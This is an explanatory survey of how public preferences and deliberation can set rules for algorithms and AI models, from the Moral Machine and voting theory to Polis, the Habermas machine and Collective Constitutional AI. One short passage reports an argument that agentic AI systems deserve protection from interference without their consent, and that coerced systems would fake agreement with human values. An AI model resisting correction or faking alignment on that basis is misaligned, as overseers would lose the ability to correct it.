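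Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, describes Rahwan's proposal as "crowdsourcing ethics". He discusses the publisher Tim O'Reilly's conditions for successful regulation by algorithm, which Rahwan endorses: understanding the desired outcome, measuring it in real time, adjusting the rules to new data, and periodically checking whether the rules themselves are right. Loke considers how to do this in practice an unresolved problem. Rahwan adds that people must first negotiate the desired outcome, which makes the problem harder.

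### Does it replace human review?

Taken literally, the formula keeps human review and adds a social contract to it. Elsewhere Rahwan writes that society's values must enter the supervision of far-reaching systems "as opposed to an individual human operator's judgment", which sounds more like a replacement. The two statements are consistent if "HITL" in the formula means supervision in general, where people watch a system, correct it and answer for it. The public would then set the goals, and the agency could still choose whether to have a caseworker check each flag.

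Rahwan gives the human in the loop two functions, catching errors and being accountable, and both are reasons to keep a person in that role. Public agreement on even the fairest credit rule would not help an applicant whose age somebody had mistyped. Society also cannot replace the accountable person, because nobody can dismiss or prosecute a society, and one voter among millions has little reason to feel responsible for a particular mistake. The social contract is best understood as a solution to a problem that human review never addressed.

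### Who the parties are and whether they can leave

Rahwan describes the contract both as a pact between human stakeholders, with machines as intermediaries, and as a contract "between humans and algorithms". The first description makes more sense because an algorithm cannot promise anything. In Hobbes's theory, too, the subjects make the agreement with one another, and the sovereign is not a party. But the company or agency that runs an algorithm has its own interests, and Rahwan includes those who govern through algorithms among the people whose interests society must balance. A contract that left out the supplier of the fraud-scoring software would be hard to enforce.

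*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It argues that AI systems capable of agency need rights, including protection from interference without their consent, because systems that people force to conform will only fake agreement with human values. That protection would undo much of Rahwan's project, because he wants the public to be able to reprogram and debug the systems that govern it.

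Whoever the parties are, it matters whether they can refuse. In *Lecture I* (2024) of a book on social relations that run through platforms and other software, the philosopher Seth Lazar rejects the idea that people authorise a platform by staying on it. He argues that staying counts as consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, so a choice between two awful platforms gives authority to neither. One person's refusal may also change nothing if enough others accept, because their choices affect everyone. And a take-it-or-leave-it offer is hardly a relation between equals. The welfare claimant has even less choice than a platform user, since she has only one state to claim from, and a pedestrian cannot opt out of other people's cars.

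Lazar doubts that a government can solve this by authorising an algorithm on everyone's behalf. Such authorisation seems to him morally irrelevant to people outside that state, such as the foreign users of a platform. People who live beneath another country's drones are outsiders in the same sense. Even for a state's own members, he thinks delegated authority may be inadequate if the algorithm pervades their lives.

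Lazar would base authority on the opportunity to resist. If people can protest or disobey without serious personal consequences and choose not to, they show at least some acceptance. Laws offer this opportunity almost by accident, because anyone can publicly break one, but software can remove the forbidden option. For example, a claimant cannot disobey a fraud score in the way she could refuse to pay a tax she considered unjust.

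Lazar also calls it a "hallucination" to believe that people could settle on the right norms, design an ideal system to implement them and then forget about governance. Rahwan mostly avoids this mistake, because he expects values and technology to keep changing each other. His example is privacy, where the usefulness of smartphones changed what people find acceptable. But if technology changes people's values, later public approval is harder to interpret, because it may show only that people have got used to a system. Hume similarly observed that nations first regarded royal families as usurpers and, after enough time, as their lawful rulers.

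A system can also do what people want without their accepting its power over them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a governed public's recognition that power is justified. It treats this as a separate regulatory aim from alignment, which concerns whether a system does what it should. Its main example is social media, which people found useful but never authorised, and which met a political backlash. By this standard, an audit could show that the welfare agency's system followed the agreed rule, but not that claimants accepted its authority.

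### Urgent decisions

Society-in-the-loop works at the pace of legislation, so the public can control urgent decisions only by making rules beforehand. For example, there is no time to consult the public when a self-driving car is about to hit a cyclist. Rahwan expects better data to shorten the time between finding a problem and adjusting the policy, but in an emergency the car must still follow the rule already in place.

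Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the contract idea further in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They accept that reaching real agreement takes a lot of time and resources, and want AI systems to approximate it with whatever time and computing power they have. The slowest method is for real people to negotiate, for instance in a legislature or a citizens' assembly. A faster method is to simulate a negotiation using models of the people affected. The fastest is usually to apply a stored rule from earlier bargains.

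Levine and colleagues suggest choosing among these methods by scoring their outcomes. An outcome's score is found by multiplying what each affected person gains from it compared with no cooperation. Gains of 9 and 1 give a score of 9, while gains of 5 and 5 give 25, although both pairs add up to 10. The score therefore favours outcomes in which nobody gains very little. The system would pick the method with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the effort it takes. It would simulate a negotiation only when the better outcome was worth the extra effort, and otherwise follow the rule. In an experiment, they used a simple prompt to encourage an AI model to make this trade-off between effort and accuracy.

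Dworkin's question applies especially to the simulated negotiation, because the people in it are a machine's guesses about real people, and the guesses may be wrong. A stored rule has more authority if real people agreed to it, but they may not have foreseen the current case. Levine and colleagues consider real bargaining most important in new situations with many parties. If the situation is also urgent, there is no time to bargain. Unless a person is there to decide, the system must then either apply a rule that people made for other cases or guess what they would have agreed to.

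## Turning public judgements into decision rules

Researchers have tried both of Rahwan's ways to settle an algorithm's trade-offs: aggregating people's actual preferences and computing what rational people would accept. Most of this work concerns machines that decide whom to put at risk or who receives something scarce. To aggregate actual preferences, researchers usually ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes, fit a model to each person's choices, combine the models, and use a voting rule to decide new cases.

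### The Moral Machine survey

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and his colleagues built to find out how people want self-driving cars to behave when an accident is unavoidable. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and clicked the outcome they preferred. Each session contained 13 dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

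The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or less fit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or not, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. These factors combine into millions of possible scenarios, too many for an ordinary survey. The researchers collected millions of answers, which let them estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over the others.

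Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. Visitors also showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men and for executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Preferences varied more between countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, with Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia in the Eastern one.

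A preference can be widespread and still conflict with a considered ethical rule. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed that cars in such dilemmas should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no priority must be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they didn't conclude that governments should follow the public instead.

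The survey also provides only a limited public mandate. Its participants were volunteers who answered without discussing the dilemmas, and they could not choose for the car to treat everyone equally, an option Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later found many people prefer.

### From answers to a rule

Rahwan's team designed the Moral Machine to study people, but its data can also be used to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, including Rahwan, built a system from 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). They argue that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without producing a specification that engineers could program, so a machine should rely on people's aggregated opinions in the meantime.

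In a small example of the method, the hypothetical welfare agency shows three residents pairs of suspicious claims and asks which claim in each pair it should investigate first. A computer works out from their answers how much weight each resident gives to each feature of a claim. All three add 1 point for every €1,000 of unexplained income. For households with children, one resident subtracts nothing, another subtracts 1 point and the third subtracts 2.

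The agency then averages the weights, which gives a rule of 1 point per €1,000 of unexplained income, minus 1 point for children. It receives two new claims, one from a family with €2,000 of unexplained income and one from a single man with €1,500. The family scores 1 and the man scores 1.5, so the agency investigates the man first. The resident who ignores children would have started with the family, but the other two agree with the result.

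People don't answer perfectly consistently, so the model assumes that a person's opinion of an option varies around its score, following a bell curve. In the version Noothigattu and colleagues used, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores half a point more than the other, as the man's claim does, has a 69% chance, and one that scores a full point more has an 84% chance. To fit the model, the computer looks for the weights that make a person's recorded answers most probable.

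The real system has 23 weights, for features such as the number of people, whether they are crossing legally, and the numbers of pregnant women, doctors and dogs. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights in advance, so in an emergency the car only has to score its options and choose the one with the highest score. They would use the system only when there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no legal rule that resolves it.

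Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models produced the right winner 84.3% of the time. This rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons, and fell to 74.6% with 20 features and 30 comparisons. Moral Machine visitors averaged only about 14 comparisons each, so many of the individual models are probably crude. The researchers expected averaging the models to cancel out much of the error, and Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by using everyone's answers to help estimate each person's weights.

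Averaging the models rarely changed the winner. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But this only tests whether the average represents the models. It cannot show whether the system represents the 1.3 million people, because nobody knows what they would have chosen in those dilemmas.

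Choosing which features to include is also difficult. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to let gender and profession influence who dies, and that the dilemmas omit the probability and degree of harm. A real car would usually choose between risks of injury, and could rarely identify a pedestrian as a doctor. At the welfare agency, somebody would likewise have to decide whether residents may take a claimant's nationality into account. The people who write the questions therefore partly determine the result before anybody votes.

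### When voting rules disagree

Even if everyone's preferences are known exactly, different voting rules can give different results. Suppose nine residents must choose a fraud threshold of 0.9 (X), 0.8 (Y) or 0.7 (Z). Four rank them X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, Y, X. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so X wins with four votes. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third, so Y wins with 12 points, against 8 for X and 7 for Z.

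| Threshold | First choices | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| X (0.9) | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Y (0.8) | 3 | 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12 |
| Z (0.7) | 2 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |

Plurality picks X, although five of the nine residents like it least. The Borda count picks Y, which is nobody's last choice. The agency could truthfully describe either result as the outcome of a public vote, so whoever picks the voting rule has some power over the threshold.

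In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. If there are at least three options, no procedure can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
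- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Plurality breaks the condition about pairs in the residents' vote. If the agency withdraws Z, the two people who wanted it switch to Y, and Y beats X by five votes to four. The winner changes from X to Y although nobody has changed their mind about either. The Borda count still picks Y, but it breaks the same condition in other cases. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins, but y wins if u and v are removed. This would be a serious fault in a car, because the options differ from one emergency to the next and the car's choices could be glaringly inconsistent.

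The residents still have a reasonable choice despite Arrow's theorem, which does not show that all voting rules are equally good. A majority prefers Y to either alternative, by five votes to four over X and seven to two over Z. The theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, and many actual combinations cause no trouble. Here, each resident has a favourite threshold and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. When an odd number of voters have preferences like that, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. If the nine residents are ordered by favourite threshold, the fifth wants 0.8, which is Y.

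Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, which do not show how strongly people feel. It does not cover rules that use strength of feeling, but such rules require somebody to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

Noothigattu and colleagues avoid the disagreement between voting rules another way, by proving that, under their model, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first under any voting rule that meets some mild conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike, and an option must never do worse because people rank it higher. Plurality and the Borda count both qualify. They also prove that under the Borda count the system's choices stay consistent when options are removed.

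But plurality and Borda still disagree about the residents' threshold. They agree in the system because averaging has replaced the voters with random variation around one set of weights. This model cannot represent four voters who want X and five who rank it last. The decision to average therefore matters more than the choice of voting rule, which becomes unimportant after averaging.

### Food donations and kidney transplants

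The best test of these methods outside hypothetical accidents involved 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves volunteers a long drive, but may leave other pantries with less. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff, who designed an algorithm to choose the recipients.

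Each participant built a model of their own views. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients and the Borda count combines the rankings. Unlike the Moral Machine system, WeBuildAI keeps the individual models and holds a vote among them on every case, which is practical because there are only a few dozen voters and decisions can take longer than a split second. Staff receive the algorithm's recommendations with explanations and make the final decision. WeBuildAI therefore combines public control over the rule with a human in the loop.

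The voters in this project were also better informed than Moral Machine visitors. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. In a test on past donations, Lee and colleagues found that the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants considered the algorithm fair, and building the models revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions.

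In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried a related method on kidney exchanges. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible join a pool, and an algorithm looks for swaps that give as many of them as possible a kidney. Exchanges also give some patients priority, using weights that committees often set opaquely. The researchers tried to derive these weights from public judgement.

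They first asked 100 people online which characteristics should and should not count, and kept the three that most people thought should: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. This gave participants a say over the features as well as the weights. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. There are eight such patients and 28 possible pairs. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 6.4%.

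Freedman and colleagues used these choices to calculate a score for each type of patient. A patient's predicted chance of being chosen over another is their score divided by the sum of the two scores. The most popular patient has a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission has 0.236, so the first has a predicted 81% chance of being chosen over the second (1 ÷ 1.236).

That doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. People may agree almost unanimously on a small difference, and Noothigattu and colleagues considered confusing agreement with importance the main weakness of the method. Freedman and colleagues reduce the problem by using the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that help the same number of patients. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results hardly changed.

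In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm found a kidney for about 62% of patients of every type. The algorithm that used public preferences helped about as many patients overall, but matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. The preferences affected almost only the patients who already had the poorest chances, those in pairs with hard-to-match blood types (for example, where the patient has type O).

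WeBuildAI came closest to practical use, because it worked with a functioning charity and its voters were people the algorithm would affect, but its improvement in equity comes from a test on old data. Noothigattu and colleagues tested their system on stored dilemmas, not in a car. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange, because their online participants may not represent the public and had no medical advice about, for example, the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), used survey data from a team at Duke University to account for disagreement about whom to prioritise.

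Public control over an allocation rule has gone further in budgeting. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process in which a committee of citizens set some parameters of a voting algorithm before the algorithm divided money among projects. The committee's choices affected which projects received funding. Each participant then got a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget, so they could see what their vote had achieved.

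### Agreement without a vote

In 2017, the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a "Rawlsian algorithm" for self-driving cars that doesn't require anybody's opinion. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under every possible manoeuvre. It then chooses the one that self-interested people would accept behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, not knowing whether they will be passenger or pedestrian. Leben thinks they would follow the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst-off person does best.

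Suppose option A gives a passenger a 0.9 chance of survival and a pedestrian a 0.3 chance, while option B gives the passenger 0.6 and the pedestrian 0.5. The lowest chance is 0.3 under A and 0.5 under B, so a car following maximin would pick B. The expected number of survivors is 1.2 under A and 1.1 under B, so a car that minimised expected deaths would pick A.

Leben's method avoids several problems with surveys. It ignores gender and social status, and it doesn't let a car-owning majority vote to shift risk onto pedestrians. But it depends heavily on the claim that people behind the veil would choose maximin. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the best average result. Someone equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian would therefore prefer A, which gives them a 60% chance of survival, to B, which gives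 them 55%.

The main objection to maximin is that it can sacrifice a great deal for a tiny gain to the worst-off person. Suppose one manoeuvre gives each of five passengers a 0.99 chance of survival and a pedestrian 0.49, while another gives all six people 0.5. Maximin favours the second because its lowest chance of survival is 0.5 rather than 0.49. The pedestrian's chance improves by one percentage point, but expected deaths rise from 0.56 to 3. Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a person who lived by maximin would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash.

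Rawls replied that maximin makes sense only under special conditions. People behind his veil have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above a decent minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He also objected to adding up benefits across people, because one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. This objection supports B in Leben's example, since the pedestrian gets nothing from the passenger's extra safety.

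The reply is less convincing for the manoeuvre with five passengers. The car has estimates of the probabilities, and passengers who give up nearly half their chance of survival lose far more than a luxury. Rawls wrote in 1974 that maximin was meant for society's basic institutions and not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Leben could answer that a rule for millions of cars is more like an institution. But then most people would sometimes be passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so they could reasonably consider how often they would be in each role. In the first example, a person does better under A if they expect to be the passenger in more than 40% of such accidents. People who mostly walk would have good reason to prefer B.

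Other forms of hypothetical agreement are less extreme than maximin. The contractualist method that Levine and colleagues proposed for AI systems in 2025 multiplies people's gains, which protects the worst-off person while still counting the effects on everyone else. In Leben's example, if both people would otherwise certainly die, A scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the method chooses B, as maximin does. With five passengers, however, multiplying all six survival chances strongly favours the manoeuvre that gives each passenger a 0.99 chance.

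### Combining preferences for AI models

AI developers already use people's choices between paired options on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists this among the technical ways to give stakeholders a say in how a model behaves, but cautions that people may tire of repeated consultations without tangible results.

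Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note in *The End Justifies the Mean* that the usual training process pools all the evaluators' answers and fits one collective model. They study a method that keeps more information about disagreement by giving each person their own weights, then combining these into a fixed rule. The default is to average the weights, as in the Moral Machine system, but they show that this can be very unfair to minorities.

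Suppose 60% of a food charity's voters want larger organisations to come first, 40% want smaller ones to, and both groups care equally strongly. The average weight on size is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because this is positive, the rule puts the larger organisation first every time. Losing one vote is normal in a democracy, but an automated rule can overrule the same minority in thousands of decisions.

Baharav and colleagues propose that a group with 40% of the voters should agree with at least 40% of the rule's comparisons in the long run. They treat each set of weights as an arrow and average the angles between the arrows to get an angular mean. In the charity's case, the two arrows are 180 degrees apart, and the angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority's arrow and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the features of the cases are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting rule agrees with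 the majority 60% of the time and with the minority 40% of the time. They prove that the angular mean meets their standard in general when cases are spread this way.

The charity's example also shows a drawback of this solution, which is that it can give weight to a feature neither group mentioned. A rule cannot point 72 degrees away from "larger first" by using size alone, so it must add another feature, such as distance, which would get about three times as much weight as size. Each group gets its share of agreement, but partly by coincidence, and a voter who asked why a small pantry had lost might not be satisfied by the explanation.

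How much this matters depends on how divided people are. Baharav and colleagues compared five procedures on three sets of real preferences, including those from the Moral Machine and WeBuildAI. In the original data, people agreed enough that all five procedures, including plain averaging, easily met the standard. When the researchers selected voters who disagreed more, the angular mean did substantially better than the average. A voting method that adjusts to each batch of cases did better still, but it has no fixed weights that people could inspect in advance. Averaging may therefore be adequate where people broadly agree, but it is least suitable for disputes where a minority most needs protection.

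*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a more direct role for the public, in which different people contribute models that together form one AI system. It suggests that the models could rank the options for a decision and combine their rankings by the Borda count, as in WeBuildAI. This is still only a suggestion, because the researchers themselves assembled and ran the systems they tested. They also mention weighting votes by how much each model contributes to the system's results. That might encourage people to contribute good models, but it would give those with the most data and expertise more say than the people the decisions affect.

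## Letting citizens deliberate and write the rules

Surveys and voting rules take people's opinions as they are, while advocates of deliberation want people to test their opinions first by learning about the question and discussing it with others who disagree. AI companies have used some deliberative methods to write rules for how AI models should behave.

### Why deliberate instead of taking a poll

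Suppose the welfare agency polls residents on whether to lower the fraud threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 to catch 300 more frauds a year. Many would probably agree. Many of the same residents would probably object if the agency asked whether to investigate 3,700 more honest people a year, although both questions describe the same change. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that polls can be sensitive to wording, usually cover only a few judgements and leave no room to discuss different views. Residents who spent a weekend discussing the question would learn both numbers and might think of an option the poll left out, such as phoning people before stopping a payment.

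Discussion also exposes people to objections and makes them give reasons. In a private vote, a taxpayer can choose the lower threshold because it saves him money. That reason won't persuade the claimant sitting opposite him in a discussion, so he has to look for one she could accept too, such as that fraud uses up money meant for people like her. If he can't find one, he may change his mind.

Real discussions often fall short of this. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, note that some people are heard more than others, and that some may take extreme positions to pull the result their way. They describe the research on citizens' assemblies as mixed. Deliberation can bring opinions together or polarise them, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

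Deliberation is also hard to do with many people. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think the issue through. A referendum achieves the first two aims but not the third. An online forum can have plenty of participants and debate, but organised groups may dominate it. A well-run meeting of a hundred people can be equal and thoughtful, but it leaves almost everyone out.

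### Choosing citizens by lot

The organisers of a mini-public typically invite a large number of people at random and draw the members by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, gender and region. The members hear from and question experts and people the decision affects, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and agree on recommendations. The lottery prevents a lobby group from filling the seats with its supporters. But people who decline the invitation may differ from those who accept in ways the adjustment doesn't correct for.

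In 2019 two citizens' juries in England considered how much accuracy to give up for an AI system that can explain its decisions, which is not a purely technical question. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, helped organise them. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days to consider stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, job recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors preferred accuracy in the medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, drew on the juries' conclusions in their 2020 guidance that organisations should consider context when explaining AI decisions. The guidance is not a statutory code, so the jurors influenced official advice but did not make a rule.

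Public deliberation has changed an algorithm more directly in the United States, though the participants were not chosen by lottery. According to Tessler and colleagues, the system for allocating kidneys to people on the waiting list took account of how long they had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether the system was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. A 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation produced a new algorithm that weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

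### How Polis finds common ground

Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people more quickly. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns the votes into groups:

1. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. If a participant has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
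2. It reduces this large table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

Nobody has to declare a party or an identity, because the groups come entirely from the votes. Polis then looks for statements that every group tends to support. For each group, it adds 1 to the number of agreements and divides the result by the number of votes plus 2. It multiplies the results for all the groups to get a score called group-informed consensus:

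score = product over all groups of (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keep a few early votes from counting too much. Suppose the welfare agency's residents form a group of 100 and a group of 50, and everyone votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Total support | Score |
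|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 73% | 81/102 × 31/52 = 0.47 |
| B | 95 | 10 | 70% | 96/102 × 11/52 = 0.20 |
| C | 100 | 15 | 77% | 101/102 × 16/52 = 0.30 |

A and B have almost the same total support, but A scores more than twice as high because most of the smaller group agrees with it. C would win an ordinary vote but scores well below A. A small group united against a statement can therefore keep it off the list of common ground.

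This protection depends on how the software draws the groups, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If disabled claimants are spread across both groups, their objections hardly affect the score. This is the main criticism in *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that the score can be higher when support is uneven. In its example, 60 of 100 people support a statement, and the population divides into groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agrees, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If only 30 people in the large group agree but everyone in the small one does, the product is 0.43.

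Other processes use the lowest approval rate in any group, which would favour the even split. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used this rule to find points of consensus, but acknowledges that the rule ignores group size and lets the least agreeable group decide.

Blair and colleagues propose measures that don't rely on fixed groups. One counts how often each pair of people who support a statement disagree about other statements. The more these pairs disagree, the higher the statement scores. In tests that included real Polis votes, the measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method. This matters because most participants vote on only a small share of the statements.

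Taiwan used Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber, among other issues. But Polis does only part of what a mini-public does. Participants read other people's opinions, but the process is built around separate statements and votes, and Tessler and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that it may therefore miss the reasoning behind them. Small and colleagues describe the result as a map for later stages of decision-making. For the agency, Polis might show that both groups want a phone call before a payment stops, but officials or a mini-public would still have to write the rule.

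### The Habermas machine

The "Habermas machine", which researchers led by Google DeepMind described in 2024, uses people's reasons as well as their votes to mediate between people who never talk to each other directly. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In the experiments, people in groups of about five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a few. The participants then ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine used to write new versions for another vote.

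This resembles a simulated negotiation, but real people vote on the results, so they can reject a draft that misrepresents them. In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. The mediators could not revise their statements after criticism, and the comparison left out the machine's revised versions.

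More importantly, groups became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, which is zero when a group is evenly split. The gap grew by about eight percentage points after deliberation with the machine. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. However, opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation itself may matter more than whether a human or a machine does it.

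The researchers tested whether agreement simply meant that minorities had given in by estimating how close each statement was to the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after people had criticised those statements. The statements therefore reflected minority opinions, but participants' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

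In 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen by stratified lot to represent the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. But the assembly skipped the usual stage where members question experts. The machine does not check facts, so if everyone in a group is misinformed, the statement it produces may be too. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes that the machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. It therefore lacks much of what makes a mini-public better than a poll.

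Critics also doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues partly accept this, since their method lacks body language and the chance to get to know other participants. They answer the objection about consensus by saying that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement.

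That reply is a problem for anyone who needs a decision rule. Residents on both sides might endorse a statement that accurately describes their dispute about the threshold, but the agency still wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

The machine also remains untested with groups of more than five people, though Tessler and colleagues think it could handle hundreds. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator reduces the work of mediating, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save people time, but they would not learn from the objections their representatives heard.

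### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could write the rules for a language model. They used Constitutional AI, which extends reinforcement learning from human feedback by having a model also judge which of two answers is better. The model judges them using a written list of principles, the "constitution", which the company normally writes.

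For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used a version of Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

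The votes divided participants into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues selected statements in order of group-informed consensus, highest first, until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in both groups. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the model.

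The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It placed more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

- **Ability:** The two models did almost equally well. The public model got 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and language, against 72.4% for the standard model, and 85.6% against 85.2% on school mathematics.
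- **Bias:** The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.
- **Political opinions:** The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.
- **Human ratings:** People found the models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. This means that people would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. But the paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

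Public rules therefore made little difference to the model's abilities and may have made it less biased. It is harder to tell whether the model obeyed them. Huang and colleagues didn't measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had studied how closely such a model follows a particular principle. There were some signs that the rules had an effect, such as when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

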